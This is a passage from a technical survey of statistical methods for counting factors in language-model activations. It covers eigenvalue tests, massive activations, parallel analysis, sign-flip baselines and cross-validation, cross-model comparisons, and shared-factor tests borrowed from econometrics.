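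The test statistic should be near 0 for a true factor and near 1 for the first false one. Hu and colleagues end the count at the first eigenvalue whose statistic exceeds 0.4. They also run an existing estimator and take the smaller of the two counts, because the test may count ordinary noise as factors when the data has no extreme values.

In 500 simulations of the example with two factors, Onatski's 2010 estimator, used alone, found the correct number of factors 53 percent of the time. Adding the test raised this to 90 percent. With much heavier tails and stronger factors, adding the test raised the success rate from 29 to 84 percent. The test sometimes removed a true factor, but with this estimator the count was too low in at most about 5 percent of simulations.

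Hu and colleagues also applied the test to daily returns of 49 industries in the last quarter of 1987, which includes the October stock-market crash. Onatski's estimator found three factors, and the test reduced the count to one. 20 October alone accounted for 71 percent of the second component's variance but 0.3 percent of the first's. Hu and colleagues chose this period after exploring the data, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

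### Massive activations in language models

Extreme values in language models are more regular. Massive activations are very large values at a few tokens, in a few fixed coordinates. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and underscores. They start in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and shrink near the end.

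*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces very large activations to the feed-forward (MLP) block of the first layer in Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models. Later layers receive most of their large values through the residual stream's running sum instead of creating them again. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that feed-forward blocks can make the affected token hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others, and that the effect is strongest at one layer.

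Changing the architecture may not remove very large activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the output. The large first-token value reappeared inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the value larger.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain up to 95 percent of the variance in each layer. The count dropped sharply in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where very few components were enough, but fell gradually in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. The sharp drops coincided with very large activations. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

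Part of this contrast may come from which words were sampled. Li and Subramani recorded activations at chosen words within sentences. Llama and Gemma normally place a special marker before the text, so a sentence's first word is not its first token. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia do not add one by default, so the first word can receive the massive activation.

These layers can contain a lot of information despite their low count. Simple classifiers identified English grammatical features, such as singular or plural, with about 90 percent accuracy or more throughout the models.

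An outlier's effect on the factor tests depends on its size. Suppose a million tokens come from documents of 500 tokens each, and the first token of each document has the same large value in one fixed coordinate. Everything else is as in the one-factor example, with independent noise of variance 1. The true number of factors is one.

| Outlier value | Outlier eigenvalue | Share of variance | Participation ratio | IC₂ | Eigenvalue ratio | Trapani, 400 draws |
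|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 2,923 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 21 | 0.5% | 2,746 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,997 | 33% | 9.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 49,901 | 92% | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

IC₂ counts both the outlier and the factor in every case. The eigenvalue ratio again gives a count of one for the two largest outliers, which looks correct, but it counts the outlier and leaves out the factor. Trapani's test makes the same mistake in the last row, because the outlier raises the average eigenvalue to about 13, which also raises the cut-off.

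Hu and colleagues' test would not help here, because they assume that an observation's length is independent of its direction, so each extreme observation points in a different direction. The first tokens in this example all point in the same direction. With 2,000 of them, the random weights average out, the statistic is close to zero, and the test classifies the outlier as a true factor.

### Centring, standardising and dropping outliers

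Common ways of preparing the data have very different effects on such an outlier. The next table uses an outlier value of 1,000.

| Preparation | Outlier eigenvalue | IC₂ count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,001 | 2 |
| Subtract each coordinate's mean | 1,997 | 2 |
| Also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Scale each token vector to the same length | 9.2 | 2 |
| Drop the first token of each document | 1 | 1 |

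Centring barely matters for massive activations, because a value of 1,000 in one token out of 500 shifts the coordinate's mean by only 2. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) distinguishes these from outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the last layer that take extreme values for most inputs. Centring matters much more for outlier dimensions. If such a coordinate stays close to 50 for every token, it adds about 2,500 to the largest eigenvalue without centring and almost nothing with it. If the coordinate varies widely between tokens, the large eigenvalue remains after centring.

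Standardising removes the outlier in this example because it sits in a single coordinate. If the same tokens had large values in four coordinates, those coordinates would be almost perfectly correlated after standardising, and their shared eigenvalue would be about 4. IC₂ would not count it, but a noise-edge test would. Standardising also shrinks the ordinary variation in the affected coordinates nearly to zero, so a factor that acts mainly through them could disappear. The result also depends on the axes. If a rotation had spread the outlier evenly over all coordinates, it would still dominate after standardising.

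Robust covariance estimates reduce the influence of long vectors without singling out coordinates. *High dimensional matrix estimation through elliptical factor models* uses two. The spatial-sign covariance matrix centres the data on a robust midpoint, scales every vector to length 1 and averages the outer products of the scaled vectors. When length and direction are independent, as in Hu and colleagues' model, this preserves the true eigenvectors. The scaling can distort the eigenvalues, especially when a few directions dominate. Tyler's estimator addresses this by measuring each vector's length relative to the estimated covariance, so a vector along a high-variance direction doesn't count as unusually long.

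Scaling to a common length also resembles the root-mean-square normalisation inside many language models, so the resulting spectrum is closer to what the blocks receive. But scaling does not remove an outlier that recurs in the same direction. In the example, it lowers the outlier's eigenvalue from 1,997 to 9.2, which is still above the IC₂ cut-off of about 8.3, so IC₂ counts it. The scaled eigenvalue would be about the same for any very large outlier, whatever its original size. With documents of 1,000 tokens, the eigenvalue would be about 5 and IC₂ would leave it out, so the count would depend on how the researcher divided the text.

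Dropping the first token of each document removes this outlier completely and discards 0.2 percent of the data. Removing massive activations at full stops and other tokens requires another rule, such as a limit on vector length, and the researcher should check whether the count changes with the limit. Dropping whole coordinates is harder to justify. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* finds that the outlier dimensions of the last layer help models predict common words, so deleting them removes a direction that the output depends on.

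## Can a noise baseline built from the data repair the tests?

Unequal variances, dependent tokens and very large activations all shift the noise edge away from the value given by the Marchenko-Pastur formula. A researcher can instead scramble the activations to remove the structure while keeping as much of the noise as possible, then compare the eigenvalues of the real and scrambled data. The right kind of scrambling corrects several of these errors, but it does not give a stable count when the spectrum has no gap.

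### Parallel analysis

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 as a comparison with simulated random data. Buja and Eyuboglu (1992), in *Remarks on Parallel Analysis*, introduced a version that shuffles the real data instead. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, set out steps that look like this for activations:

1. Subtract each coordinate's mean.
2. Shuffle the values of each coordinate across tokens, using a separate random order for every coordinate.
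3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data. Do this for 19 different shuffles.
4. Count the first direction if its eigenvalue exceeds the first eigenvalue of every shuffle, or a chosen percentile of them.
5. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second shuffled eigenvalues, and continue until one falls short.

With 19 shuffles, pure noise passes the first comparison one time in 20. A stricter variant compares every real eigenvalue with the largest eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

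Shuffling removes the correlation between coordinates but keeps the variance of each one. In the one-factor example with 4,096 coordinates and a million tokens, the largest shuffled eigenvalue is about 1.14, so the test counts only the factor, whose eigenvalue is 42. For the coordinates with variances between 0.8 and 1.2, the real and shuffled noise edges are both about 1.26, so the count is usually zero instead of several hundred. The count is also usually zero for the stream with one high-variance coordinate, because that coordinate still has a variance of 42 after shuffling.

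Dobriban and Owen also calculate the shuffled noise edge directly from the coordinates' variances. This removes the randomness and avoids decomposing a huge matrix 19 more times.

Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proves that parallel analysis finds the factors that stand clearly above the noise if:

- there are many coordinates,
- each factor loads on more than a few of them, and
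- shuffling does not change the distribution of the noise.

The second condition is easy to meet. In simulations with 300 variables, a factor that loaded on only six was enough. The theorem doesn't cover samples in which T grows much faster than N, but the simulated failures there occurred with only three variables, and ten were enough to avoid them. The theorem also excludes factors as strong as the pervasive ones in econometrics. The third condition is the main problem for activations, because shuffling individual tokens destroys the dependence between neighbouring ones. Dobriban leaves the case of correlated noise open.

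### How a large factor hides smaller ones

Shuffling spreads a factor's variance over many directions but does not remove it. A strong factor therefore raises the baseline and can hide weaker ones, which Dobriban calls shadowing. If a factor with eigenvalue Λ loads evenly on all coordinates and the noise has variance 1, the shuffled noise edge is about

(1 + √γ)² (1 + Λ/N)

With 4,096 coordinates and a million tokens, a factor with an eigenvalue of 3,200, or 44 percent of the total variance, raises the edge to 2.02 and hides a spike of 2. A factor would need an eigenvalue of about 148,000, or 97 percent of the variance, to hide the example factor at 42. Shadowing is more severe in small samples. Dobriban simulated 500 observations of 300 variables with two factors, the weaker at six times the detection threshold. Parallel analysis began to miss the weaker factor when the stronger one passed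 25 times the threshold, and missed it consistently above 35 times.

Massive activations cause a similar failure. In the earlier example with an outlier value of 1,000, the affected coordinate has a variance of about 1,997 before and after shuffling, so the largest real eigenvalue nearly equals the shuffled baseline. If it falls below that baseline, the count ends at zero and misses the factor at 42. The researcher should therefore remove such outliers first.

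Dobriban and Owen reduce shadowing with deflation, which subtracts each accepted component from the data and computes a new baseline from what remains. But deflation makes the count more variable, because each subtraction lowers the cut-off and may let in another component. They therefore also propose a higher cut-off, which keeps only components that improve the estimate of the signal. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

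A more basic problem is that shuffled data have no factors at all, so they are not a useful null for the second component once a researcher has accepted the first. The second component should be compared with data that contain exactly one factor. *GENSTRAT* (2026) does this for the strengths of 12 language models on 50 games. It takes the best one-factor approximation of the scores, adds simulated estimation noise 300 times, and computes the second factor's share of the variance each time. The real share was 16 percent, against 18 percent under the one-factor null (p = 0.19), so there was no evidence of a second factor.

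Horn's original procedure also compares every eigenvalue with those from data that have no factors. Lim and Jahng (2019) nevertheless describe it as relatively accurate, though they note long-standing doubts about its theoretical justification.

None of these changes solves the problem of a spectrum without a gap. Suppose the earlier j^(−0.8) spectrum has evenly spread eigenvectors, so that all 4,096 coordinates have the same variance. With a million tokens, parallel analysis counts about 630 directions. The stricter comparison counts about 590, the same as the noise edge based on the mean. With deflation at the ordinary cut-off, the next eigenvalue is always at least twice the new cut-off, so all 4,096 directions pass. The remaining eigenvalues never become equal, so the data are still inconsistent with independent noise after one factor, ten or a thousand.

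### Sign flips for unequal and dependent noise

Column shuffling also fails if some tokens are noisier than others. Moving values between tokens averages out these differences, which usually makes the largest shuffled eigenvalue too small. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with unequal noise in which column shuffling finds eleven components when there is only one.

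Their alternative leaves every entry in place and multiplies it by 1 or −1 at random. This preserves the size of each entry, and therefore any pattern of unequal noise, while the random signs break up the factors. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of finding a factor in pure noise is at most

1 − ⌊qR⌋/(R + 1)

where R is the number of sign-flipped copies, q is the quantile used as the cut-off, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 19 copies and q = 1, this is 5 percent. To prove that the method finds the correct number of factors in large matrices, Hong and colleagues also require that no factor be concentrated on a few rows or columns.

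Independent sign flips still destroy the dependence between tokens, so Hong and colleagues also flip whole blocks of entries together. In their simulation, noise entries were correlated within blocks of 25 observations and 15 variables. Only block flips found the single true component at every level of correlation, while the other methods found too many components as the correlation grew. Removing the correlation before applying those methods helped only up to a point.

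For activations, a natural block is one coordinate's values within one document. The next table compares the baselines on three kinds of noise that contain no factors, using 4,096 coordinates and a million tokens. Each value is the largest eigenvalue to expect.

| Noise | Real data | Column shuffling | Single sign flips | Sign flips by document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate variances from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
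| One token vector 100 times the usual length | 42 | 1.14 | 42 | 42 |
| Identical noise within documents of 500 tokens | 5.91 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 5.91 |

With column shuffling, the test counts the long token as a factor because shuffling scatters the token's entries over thousands of other tokens. In the last row, the test would count about 1,300 noise directions with either column shuffling or single sign flips. Only flipping signs by document gives the right comparison in all three cases.

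Block flips require independent blocks. Documents are a reasonable choice, but they share a vocabulary, and slow changes in a long novel may continue across any blocks a researcher cuts it into.

Instead of flipping signs, a researcher can shuffle whole documents of equal length, using a separate order for each coordinate. Using the same order for all coordinates would not change the covariance matrix, which does not depend on row order. Separate orders preserve the dependence within documents, but they also preserve effects of position. If the first token of every document has large values in four coordinates, those values still coincide after shuffling, so the outlier becomes part of the baseline.

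Hong and colleagues also applied the methods to 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths. Column shuffling gave 133 components with the ordinary comparison and one with the stricter comparison. Sign flips depended much less on the choice of comparison, giving four components with the ordinary one and two with the stricter one. Two information criteria gave 1,080. The true number is unknown, but the eigenvalue plot and the shapes of the leading components make the small counts more plausible.

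### Shuffled text and untrained networks

The methods so far scramble recorded activations. A researcher can also change the text or the network and record new activations. The resulting baseline is more realistic, but it is no longer pure noise.

| Baseline | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Column shuffling | Each coordinate's values | Correlation between coordinates, dependence between tokens |
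| Single sign flips | Size of every entry | Correlation between coordinates, dependence between tokens |
| Sign flips by document | Size of every entry, dependence within a document | Correlation between coordinates |
| Shuffling whole documents | Each coordinate's values, dependence within a document, effects of position | Other correlation between coordinates |
| Shuffled text | Trained weights, word frequencies | Word order, grammar |
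| Random weights | Text, architecture | Everything learned in training |

If a large eigenvalue remains after the words in each document are shuffled, it does not depend on grammar. It may still reflect the document's topic, because shuffling doesn't change which words the document contains.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses two baselines for a related spectrum, that of a matrix recording how strongly pairs of learned concepts occur together in DINO, a vision model. The random baseline keeps the matrix's diagonal, overall size and proportion of zeros. The shuffled baseline keeps the exact co-occurrence strengths but assigns them to different pairs. A difference from the shuffled spectrum therefore shows that it matters which concepts occur together, but part of the difference may arise because shuffling can create a matrix that no real data could produce.

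An untrained language model can have large spikes because some words are much more common than others. Suppose each word has a random embedding with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1. A word that makes up 5 percent of the text adds an eigenvalue of about 0.05 × 4,096, or 205, since every occurrence has the same vector. Any word that makes up more than about 0.2 percent of the text would pass the IC₂ cut-off.

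Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, work out how input spikes pass through fully connected layers with random weights. Each layer multiplies its input by the weights and applies a function σ to every entry. They scale σ so that σ(ξ) has mean 0 and variance 1 for a standard normal ξ, and define b as the average slope, E[σ′(ξ)]. The function then turns an input spike λ into

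b²λ + (1 − b²)

The linear part of σ passes on a share b² of the structure, and the rest acts like noise. A finite number of neurons adds further spread, as a finite sample does. A spike that falls below the detection threshold disappears into the bulk.

For tanh, b² is about 0.93. If each layer has far more neurons than there are inputs, the extra spread is negligible, and random layers weaken the input's structure gradually. A spike of 42 falls to about 39 after one layer and 21 after ten. Wang, Wu and Fan also note that some activation functions create spikes even when the input has none. This can happen when the average second derivative, E[σ″(ξ)], is not zero, as with GELU, which is common in language models. The theory does not cover attention or residual connections, so it cannot be used to predict the spectrum of an untrained transformer.

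Experiments on images show that a power law can also appear without training. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that when untrained networks were given small colour photographs, eigenvalues 11 to 200 closely followed a power law at every layer. The exponent was 1.35 for the images themselves and about 1 after a four-layer network with random weights. Training flattened the spectrum in the middle layers, to an exponent of 0.33 in one network, and steepened it in the last layer.

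Training can make variance more or less concentrated. In a simulation with two underlying variables, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that the top two components explained 14 and 12 percent of the variance before training and 57 and 43 percent afterward. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) reports that variance became less concentrated as a vision transformer trained.

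Subtracting an untrained network's count from a trained network's count would therefore be misleading, because a change in the exponent raises either the IC₂ count or the mean-based noise-edge count and lowers the other. The untrained network is more useful for checking particular directions. If a trained model's leading direction separates common words from rare ones and an untrained model has a similar direction, training is not needed to explain that direction.

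### Does the variance hold up in new data?

A held-out check needs no artificial noise. The researcher divides the documents into two halves, finds a leading eigenvector u in half A, and measures the variance along it in half B:

v = u′S_B u

Here S_B is the covariance matrix of half B. Chance correlations raise the eigenvalue in half A but do not recur in half B. The following values are for 4,096 coordinates and 16,384 independent tokens in each half, with noise of variance 1.

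| Leading direction | Variance in half A | Variance in half B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Spike of 2 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| Factor with a loading of 0.1 | 42.2 | 41.7 |

The two halves must contain different documents. If all tokens in each 500-token document share one noise vector and the researcher splits a million tokens at random, both halves contain all 2,000 noise vectors. The largest noise eigenvalue in half A is then about 5.9, and the variance along its eigenvector in half B is nearly the same. Splitting by document would lower the held-out variance to about 1.

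A direction with high held-out variance is not a sampling accident, but it may not be a factor, because a single coordinate with high variance would also pass. Reconstruction error on held-out tokens is not a valid way to choose the number of directions. The method projects the complete held-out token onto each direction, so every extra direction improves the reconstruction, even if it came from noise.

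Bi-cross-validation avoids this problem by holding out tokens and coordinates at the same time. One version divides the data matrix into four blocks:

| | Held-out coordinates | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tokens | A | B |
| Other tokens | C | D |

It then predicts block A from the other three:

Â = B Dₖ⁺ C

where Dₖ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the best rank-k approximation to D. Noise directions now make the prediction worse, so the researcher can choose the k with the smallest error. A direction that involves only one coordinate does not help, because the other coordinates cannot predict it. With a power-law spectrum, however, more tokens allow accurate estimates of more directions, so the best k should still rise with the sample size.

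In *Comparing different criteria for neural dimensionality estimation*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2025) simulated brain recordings by mixing a known number of signals and adding noise. They compared parallel analysis and cross-validation over both rows and columns with the participation ratio, fixed variance thresholds and a rule that keeps eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis and cross-validation had the smallest errors in estimating the number of dimensions and the amount of noise and, unlike the other criteria, did not keep more components as the noise increased.

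The choice of method also changed the results on real recordings from one area of the macaque brain. The participation ratio fell from 18 at rest to 11 during movement, while the estimate from parallel analysis fell only from 7 to 6. But the simulations favour parallel analysis because the added noise was Gaussian and uncorrelated between neurons, as column shuffling assumes, so they are weak evidence about activations with correlated noise.

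### Parallel analysis on models' behaviour

In 2026 several researchers applied parallel analysis to language models' benchmark scores, with models in place of tokens and benchmarks in place of coordinates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) chose five factors for a collection of benchmarks. With residual scores instead of raw ones, the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 and a sixth factor just passed the cut-off.

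In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90 percent of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. Krakauer warns that models are not independent draws from a population, because developers build each one to improve on earlier models, train them on overlapping text and optimise them for known benchmarks. Later models therefore tend to score higher on every benchmark, which raises all the correlations. Shuffling each benchmark's scores across models removes this trend from the baseline, so parallel analysis can count general progress over time as a common ability, much as persistent series produce spurious factors.

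In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) created many versions of three models by prompting or training them towards traits such as narcissism and cooperation. With 73 to 89 versions per model and 19 traits, parallel analysis gave three factors for two of the models and four for the third. It gave only one or two when they used just the 14 to 18 versions per model that they had fine-tuned on examples of a trait. The smaller sample may explain the lower counts. However, the larger sample has fewer independent observations than versions, because all the versions of a model share the same starting weights and many target the same trait by different methods.

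## Do the counted directions match structure that is shared?

Nobody knows how many factors a trained language model's activations contain, so the counts above can't be checked against a correct answer. The eigenvalue tests can, however, be checked on artificial data whose structure is known.

### Five known hidden processes

*Transformers learn factored representations* trains small transformers on sequences that five hidden processes generate side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Every combination of five symbols becomes a single token, so the vocabulary has 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The training data contains only these tokens, with no labels showing that each one stands for five separate symbols.

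To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current state of each process. The estimate for one process varies in two dimensions. For the three simpler processes, this is because the estimate consists of the probabilities of three hidden states, which must add up to 1. A model needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions to track the five processes separately, but 3⁵ − 1 = 242 to track every combination of states. The processes are independent, so tracking them separately loses no information.

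| Activations | Components for 95 percent of the variance |
|---|---|
| Prediction for separate tracking | 10 |
| Prediction for joint tracking | 135 |
| Untrained network | About 100 |
| Trained network | 11 |

The number of components fell below ten early in training, then rose slightly and settled at 11. The main network has only 120 coordinates, so it had no room for the joint version, which needs 242 dimensions. A network with 480 coordinates gives better evidence, because it had enough room for the joint version but still came close to the prediction for separate tracking.

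Eigenvalue tests should work well on such a spectrum. Suppose ten equal eigenvalues account for 95 percent of the variance and the other 110 split the rest equally. With a million tokens, Bai and Ng's IC₂, the eigenvalue ratio and Trapani's test with 400 draws would all count ten factors. But five hidden processes generate the data, so even a correct count of dimensions is twice the number of processes.

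To find which directions belong to which process, the researchers varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four fixed. They centred the activations for each fixed setting, combined them across many settings and computed the principal components. The five processes needed 14 components in total when analysed separately and 12 when analysed together, so their subspaces share few directions.

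The paper treats this near-equality as a sign that the subspaces are at right angles, but it only shows that they hardly intersect. Two lines 10 degrees apart also have two dimensions both separately and together. A second measure does test the angles. If θᵢ are the angles between two subspaces and d is the dimension of the smaller one,

overlap = (1/d) Σ cos² θᵢ

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. During training, the overlap between the first two components of each process fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes.

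The correct count also depends on the layer, because the embedding represents the symbols while the last layer represents estimates of the hidden states. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, had about 12 non-negligible singular values. Three of the five sets have three symbols, which can differ in two dimensions, and the other two have four symbols, which can differ in three, so together they need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions.

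The count also depends on when in training it is made. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens at random, so that tracking the processes separately did lose information. At every noise level, the networks compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, but with heavy noise they later expanded to more dimensions. A researcher who counted directions at an early checkpoint would have found about ten in every network.

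Different architectures can also give different counts for the same data. A simple recurrent network with 32 coordinates needed about 10 components to explain 95 percent of the variance, and one with 64 needed about 16. Both counts were far from the joint prediction, and a linear readout recovered all five processes from either network.

### A known hidden state in a pretrained model

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave sequences from hidden Markov models to Qwen3-1.7B, a model trained on ordinary text whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. An ideal observer who knows these probabilities can calculate a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

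Dai and colleagues projected the activations onto their first k principal components and trained linear probes to predict the ideal belief from the projections. The probes improved until k reached roughly 64 to 128, and adding the remaining components helped little. As a control, they shuffled the beliefs to check that the probe could not fit just any target. The range is approximate because they doubled k at each step up to 128 and then jumped to 2,048.

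With four hidden states, the belief varies in only three dimensions. The probes needed many more components because principal component analysis orders directions by variance, and the directions that encode the belief are spread over many components. The spread was widest in the middle layers. Probes also needed more components when the symbols gave less information about the state.

The next table addresses whether an eigenvalue test could have found the same range. The spectrum of these activations is not public, so the table is based on an assumed power-law spectrum with 2,048 coordinates and a million tokens.

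| Exponent | Trapani, 400 draws | IC₂ | Noise edge, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 19 | 408 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 47 | 320 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 83 | 228 |

Only the count from IC₂ with an exponent near 1 falls between 64 and 128, and this would be a coincidence. Probes for a simpler quantity, what an observer would predict from the latest symbol alone, already worked well with eight components. An eigenvalue test returns one number for a set of activations, so it can't match every probe when probes need different numbers of components.

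### Do different texts use the same directions?

The pseudonymous blogger tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, measured how many directions Llama-3-8B needs for a single short text. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the residual-stream vectors of every token at every layer and compute their singular vectors.
2. Run the model again, but project the output of every block onto the first n of these directions.
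3. Find the n at which the model assigns the text the same probability as before.

For a repetitive passage about the meaning of life, n was 1,886 out of 4,096. The length of the text may partly explain this number. The passage has roughly 70 tokens, so 32 layers give only about 2,300 vectors, and no method could find more directions than that.

tailcalled then compared four texts. For each pair, the measure of overlap was the sum of the squared cosines between the two subspaces. For random subspaces with a and b dimensions, this sum should be about ab/N, and the measured values matched it with an error of around 1 percent. Two random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions would have a sum of 868. Dividing by the dimension, as in the experiment with five processes, gives an overlap of 0.46, whereas two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of only 0.02. Researchers therefore need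 a random baseline of the right size to interpret an overlap.

The match with random subspaces doesn't rule out a modest number of shared directions. If the two texts shared 30 directions and the rest were random, the sum would rise by 1 percent, from 868 to 877, and a factor test could count exactly those 30.

A larger comparison in the same post suggests that the subspaces are not random. tailcalled combined the subspaces of 1,291 texts that Llama-3-8B had generated and calculated how many texts used each direction. The counts ranged from about 625, roughly half of the texts, to nearly all of them. If every subspace had been random, all the counts would have been within about 36 of the average. Most of the texts were mathematics exercises, so some of the sharing may come from their common subject. tailcalled describes the work as a null result from a few days of experiments and notes that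 combining all the layers may have hidden differences between them.

Shafran and colleagues fitted separate factor models to different regions. Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others cover a broad theme, such as films. When the number of regions increased, most regions in Gemma-2-2B became narrow, while most in Llama-3.1-8B stayed broad.

A global spectrum can hide such local factors completely. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common regions with the same centre and noise of variance 1, and each region has ten factors in random directions, each with an eigenvalue of 42. With the 100 million activations that Shafran and colleagues used, each region would have 100,000. IC₂ would then have a cut-off of about 8.7 times the average later eigenvalue and count ten factors in every region. In the combined data, the 10,000 local directions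 average out, the population eigenvalues all lie between about 1.01 and 1.27, and IC₂ counts no factors.

Real regions have different centres, which adds variance to the combined data, so the largest global factor could be absent within every region. Shafran and colleagues fixed the number of factors in advance, so their results do not show whether it varies between regions.

### Counting the factors that two panels share

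Economists often want to know which factors two groups of series have in common. Andreou, Gagliardini and colleagues (2019), in *Inference in Group Factor Models with an Application to Mixed Frequency Data*, developed a test for this. For two panels with the same dates, they write the series in each as

y₁ = A₁c + B₁s₁ + e₁

y₂ = A₂c + B₂s₂ + e₂

where c contains the common factors, s₁ and s₂ contain the factors specific to each panel, and e₁ and e₂ are noise.

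The test uses canonical correlations between the two panels' factors. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one panel's factors and any weighted sum of the other's. The second is the highest among sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Each common factor produces a canonical correlation of exactly 1, and all the others are below 1, so the number of common factors is the number of canonical correlations equal to 1.

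The factors are unobserved, so the procedure first has to estimate them:

1. Estimate the number of factors in each panel, k₁ and k₂, and compute that many principal components.
2. Compute the canonical correlations between the two sets of components.
3. Let k be the smaller of k₁ and k₂. Add up the k largest canonical correlations and subtract k.
4. If the result is too far below zero, reject the hypothesis of k common factors and repeat the comparison with k − 1.

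The estimate is the first k that the test does not reject, or zero if it rejects every k. As in Trapani's test, inconclusive evidence leads to a higher count.

Even a perfectly shared factor gives an estimated correlation below 1. Suppose two models share the earlier factor, with a loading of 0.1 on all 4,096 coordinates, and each adds independent noise of variance 1. Each model's estimate of the factor then contains noise with a variance of about 0.024, so the correlation between the two estimates is 0.976. Andreou and colleagues derive a correction for this bias and show that the corrected statistic has a normal distribution in large panels. *Bootstrap Inference for Group Factor Models* (Gonçalves, Koh and Perron, 2025) replaces the explicit correction with a bootstrap, which simulates the statistic from resampled data. In the paper's simulations, this brought the rate of false rejections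 closer to the chosen level.

Andreou and colleagues applied the test to US output from 1977 to 2011, with 117 industrial sectors in one panel and the rest of the economy in the other. One common factor explained about 89 percent of the growth in industrial production and 61 percent of the growth in total output.

Putting both panels into one principal component analysis is less reliable because the largest components can be specific to one panel. Computing canonical correlations on the raw series is also risky when there are many series. *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023) describes Kenneth Wachter's 1980 result that two independent data sets can have large sample canonical correlations if their dimensions are comparable to the sample size. For two unrelated models with 4,096 coordinates each, Wachter's formula gives a largest correlation of about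 0.87 with 16,384 independent tokens and 0.13 with a million. Reducing each model to ten components first would lower the 0.87 to about 0.05.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the estimated directions also have an error that does not vanish when the dimensions grow in proportion to the sample size. They give formulas for this error, which shrinks as the number of observations per dimension increases.

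The test of Andreou and colleagues works well for comparing two models, because canonical correlations do not require matching coordinates. If the models split text into tokens differently, the comparison needs a common unit, such as one vector per passage. The test is not suited to comparing two different texts in one model, because their tokens have no natural pairing.

One difficulty with applying the test to models is that it needs k₁ and k₂, which limit the number of common factors. When the spectrum has no gap, the counting rules give widely different values for both. Even if two models had identical factors, a small difference in variance could put a factor just above the cut-off in one model and just below it in the other, and the test would not count it as common.

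The definition of a common factor also requires a true canonical correlation of exactly 1. If the topic factors of two models had a true correlation of 0.99, the estimated correlation in the example would be about 0.966 instead of 0.976. With a million independent tokens, this difference is more than 100 standard errors, so the test would count no common factors. For interpretability, the sizes of the canonical correlations would be more informative than the number of them that equal 1.

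*One-step group factor analysis via penalized least squares* (2026) points out that methods based on average pairwise correlations can mistake a factor that only some groups share for a global one. This can happen when comparing more than two models. If four of five models came from the same developer, for instance, a factor that only those four share would give a correlation of 1 in six of the ten pairs.

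### Do separately trained models share directions?

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and two other kinds of network. Picozzi gave every model the same passages and measured how far apart its next-token predictions were for each pair of passages. Two models have a similar geometry if the same pairs are close and the same pairs are distant in both, even if their coordinates or vocabularies differ.

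The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between predictions. For distances between activations, it was 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last. So separately trained models have activations arranged in partly similar ways, but their predictions are more similar.

The shared part contains some information about what passages mean. A linear probe that sorts passages into eight semantic categories was correct 72 percent of the time on the model it was trained on and 66 percent on other models, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. When Picozzi used only the part specific to each model, accuracy on other models fell below chance.

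Individual eigenvectors agreed much less. Picozzi compared their overlap between model families with a null in which the displacements had the same magnitude but shared no directions beyond chance. Only about 9 percent of the raw overlap exceeded this null, mostly in the leading directions. Picozzi analyzed output geometry, so this result is only indirect evidence about the eigenvectors of activation covariance. No published study appears to have tested whether the directions a factor test counts in one model also appear in another, using a matched baseline.

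### Which directions affect the output?

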